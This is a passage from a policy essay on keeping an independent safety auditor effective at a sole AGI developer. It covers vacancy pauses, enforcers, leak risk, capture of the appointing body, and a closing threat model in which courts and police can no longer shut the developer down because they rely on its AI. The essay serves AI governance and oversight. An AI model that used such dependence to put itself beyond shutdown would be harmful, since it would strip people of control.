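An auditor who expected to be dismissed for incompetence could abuse this rule by filling the monthly summary with wild accusations and hinting at what would follow a dismissal. The rule could therefore apply automatically only to findings deposited at least 30 days before the dismissal, with management's reply printed beside them. This would leave out the newest findings, one of which might have led to the dismissal, so an outside panel could review those and decide within two weeks whether to publish them.

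### Pausing while the post is vacant

An empty audit post usually suits management. But a developer would want to fill the post if it could not start a large training run, release a model or give an AI system more access until it did.

This is also an inference, but similar ideas have been published. The Congressional Research Service points out that some US agencies cannot act when too few of their members are in office, and that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board has a quorum rule of this kind. Hastings-Woodhouse would stop the government's project at each checkpoint until the board approved the next step. A vacancy rule would apply the same idea to the auditor. The president could still dismiss the auditor, which should help the rule in court, although the courts have not considered one like it.

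Suppose the developer must pause work while it has no auditor, and each day of delay costs it $50 million. A month's vacancy would cost $1.5 billion, so management would be eager to help find a successor. The rule should also count the post as vacant when the auditor is locked out. Otherwise the developer could avoid the pause by keeping the auditor on full pay without access to its buildings or computers.

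The rule needs an enforcer that controls something the developer cannot do without. For a company, the enforcer could be a regulator that licenses large training runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest that investors, insurers, customers and providers of computing power make supervision a condition of doing business. A sole developer might own its data centers, but it would still need chips and electricity. For a government project, Congress could forbid spending on new training runs during a vacancy, though it might be hard to find anyone with standing to sue if the president spent the money anyway. In a consortium, the countries that supplied the chips could stop deliveries.

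Anyone who could create or prolong a vacancy would gain a great deal of power. An auditor who hated the project could stop it by resigning. A Senate that opposed it could refuse to confirm any auditor. The Congressional Research Service says senators can already do this to agencies that need a minimum number of members. A foreign government might try to blackmail the auditor into leaving.

To reduce these dangers, a deputy could hold the post for up to 60 days before the pause began. The appointing body would have to choose a successor in that time, and a second body would choose if it failed. But management would also have 60 days without the auditor it had just removed, so a deputy should delay the pause only if management had not chosen that deputy. Security work and safety research should continue during the pause, and so should existing services, since hospitals and power companies might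 depend on them.

The stop powers that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would take effect only after enough companies had signed. A sole developer would have no competitors to wait for. But if the government believed that another country was catching up, it would probably waive the rule at the worst time. Any waiver should require a public vote and expire after a month.

The outside copies are the cheapest of these designs and the least open to abuse, and any AGI developer could start making them now. The vacancy pause would probably protect the auditor most because it makes removing the auditor immediately expensive, but it also carries the most risk. A legislature should try it on a small scale first, perhaps by pausing only new releases.

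### More secrets in more hands

Each protection gives more people access to information that thieves and foreign governments want. Adding 20 auditors to 2,000 employees with access increases the number of possible leakers by only 1%, but a spy would rather recruit an auditor because auditors may know about every part of the project, while most employees know about only one.

Developers can reduce the danger without excluding the auditors. Gomez and colleagues consider several arrangements, including different levels of access for different auditors, time limits, and clean rooms for examining sensitive material. Some extra risk would remain, but it seems worth accepting, because the leaders of a sole developer could otherwise hide nearly anything by calling it secret.

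### An unelected veto

One objection is that an unelected auditor who can stop the most important project in the world has a kind of political power. This objection is weaker at a private company, where the founder is also unelected, and much stronger when the auditor could overrule an elected president. The majority in *Slaughter* had similar reasons for wanting officials to answer to the president.

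The auditor should therefore be able to act alone only briefly. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting a supervisor impose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. The company would have a quick right of appeal, and someone would also review the supervisor's decisions not to act. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further in one respect by letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run, though more senior people would have to approve a longer pause.

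A legislature could have the final decision on a long pause, provided it voted in public. The auditor would then be giving legislators time to decide. The vacancy rule needs the same limit, or a dispute over one appointment could delay the project for years.

### When the outside body is captured

The developer's leaders have much to gain from capturing the body that appoints the auditor, and the experts on that body may have worked for the developer or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms, published interests and a waiting period before a supervisor's staff may join the company. They accept that these rules would reduce dependence and make it more visible, but would not end it.

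The proposed removal rule for the independent body could make capture worse. If only the other members can remove a member, three captured members of a five-person body can expel the two honest ones. Removal would be safer if an outside judge also had to find cause.

Dividing the work among several organizations, preferably in different countries, would also help. One could appoint the auditor, another could hold the copies, and an arbitrator whom neither had chosen could decide whether to dismiss the auditor. The leaders would then have to capture several organizations and would risk exposure each time they tried. But each organization might assume that another was dealing with the problem.

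### When no one outside can enforce anything

All of these designs assume that a court, regulator, legislature or foreign government can still make the developer obey, which may not always be true. A sole AGI developer might one day provide the systems that the police, army and tax authorities use every day. A judge could still order the developer to let the auditor back in, but the officials enforcing the order would depend on the developer's AI to do so.

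No clause in a charter would help then. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a contract binds least when it matters most, and the same could become true of a statute. Employees might still refuse to work, but that threat would weaken as AI took over their jobs.

The coups report recommends giving several independent parties access to the most powerful AI, so that no small group has it alone. This would do more than any rule about auditors to ensure that an outside enforcer still exists, but it would give more people a chance to steal or misuse the technology. It might also end the developer's monopoly, which some governments would have created on purpose.

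An auditor can help mainly by giving a warning before that point. A legislature could require the auditor to report every three months on whether the government could still shut down the developer's data centers without the developer's help. This is another inference, and the assessment would involve a lot of judgment. The auditor would have to examine who controlled the electricity supply, which public services would fail in a shutdown, and whether the police could enter the buildings if the developer's AI ran the locks. The pause on new training runs should begin while the auditor still thinks a shutdown is possible but has doubts, because once it is clearly impossible, the developer could ignore the pause.
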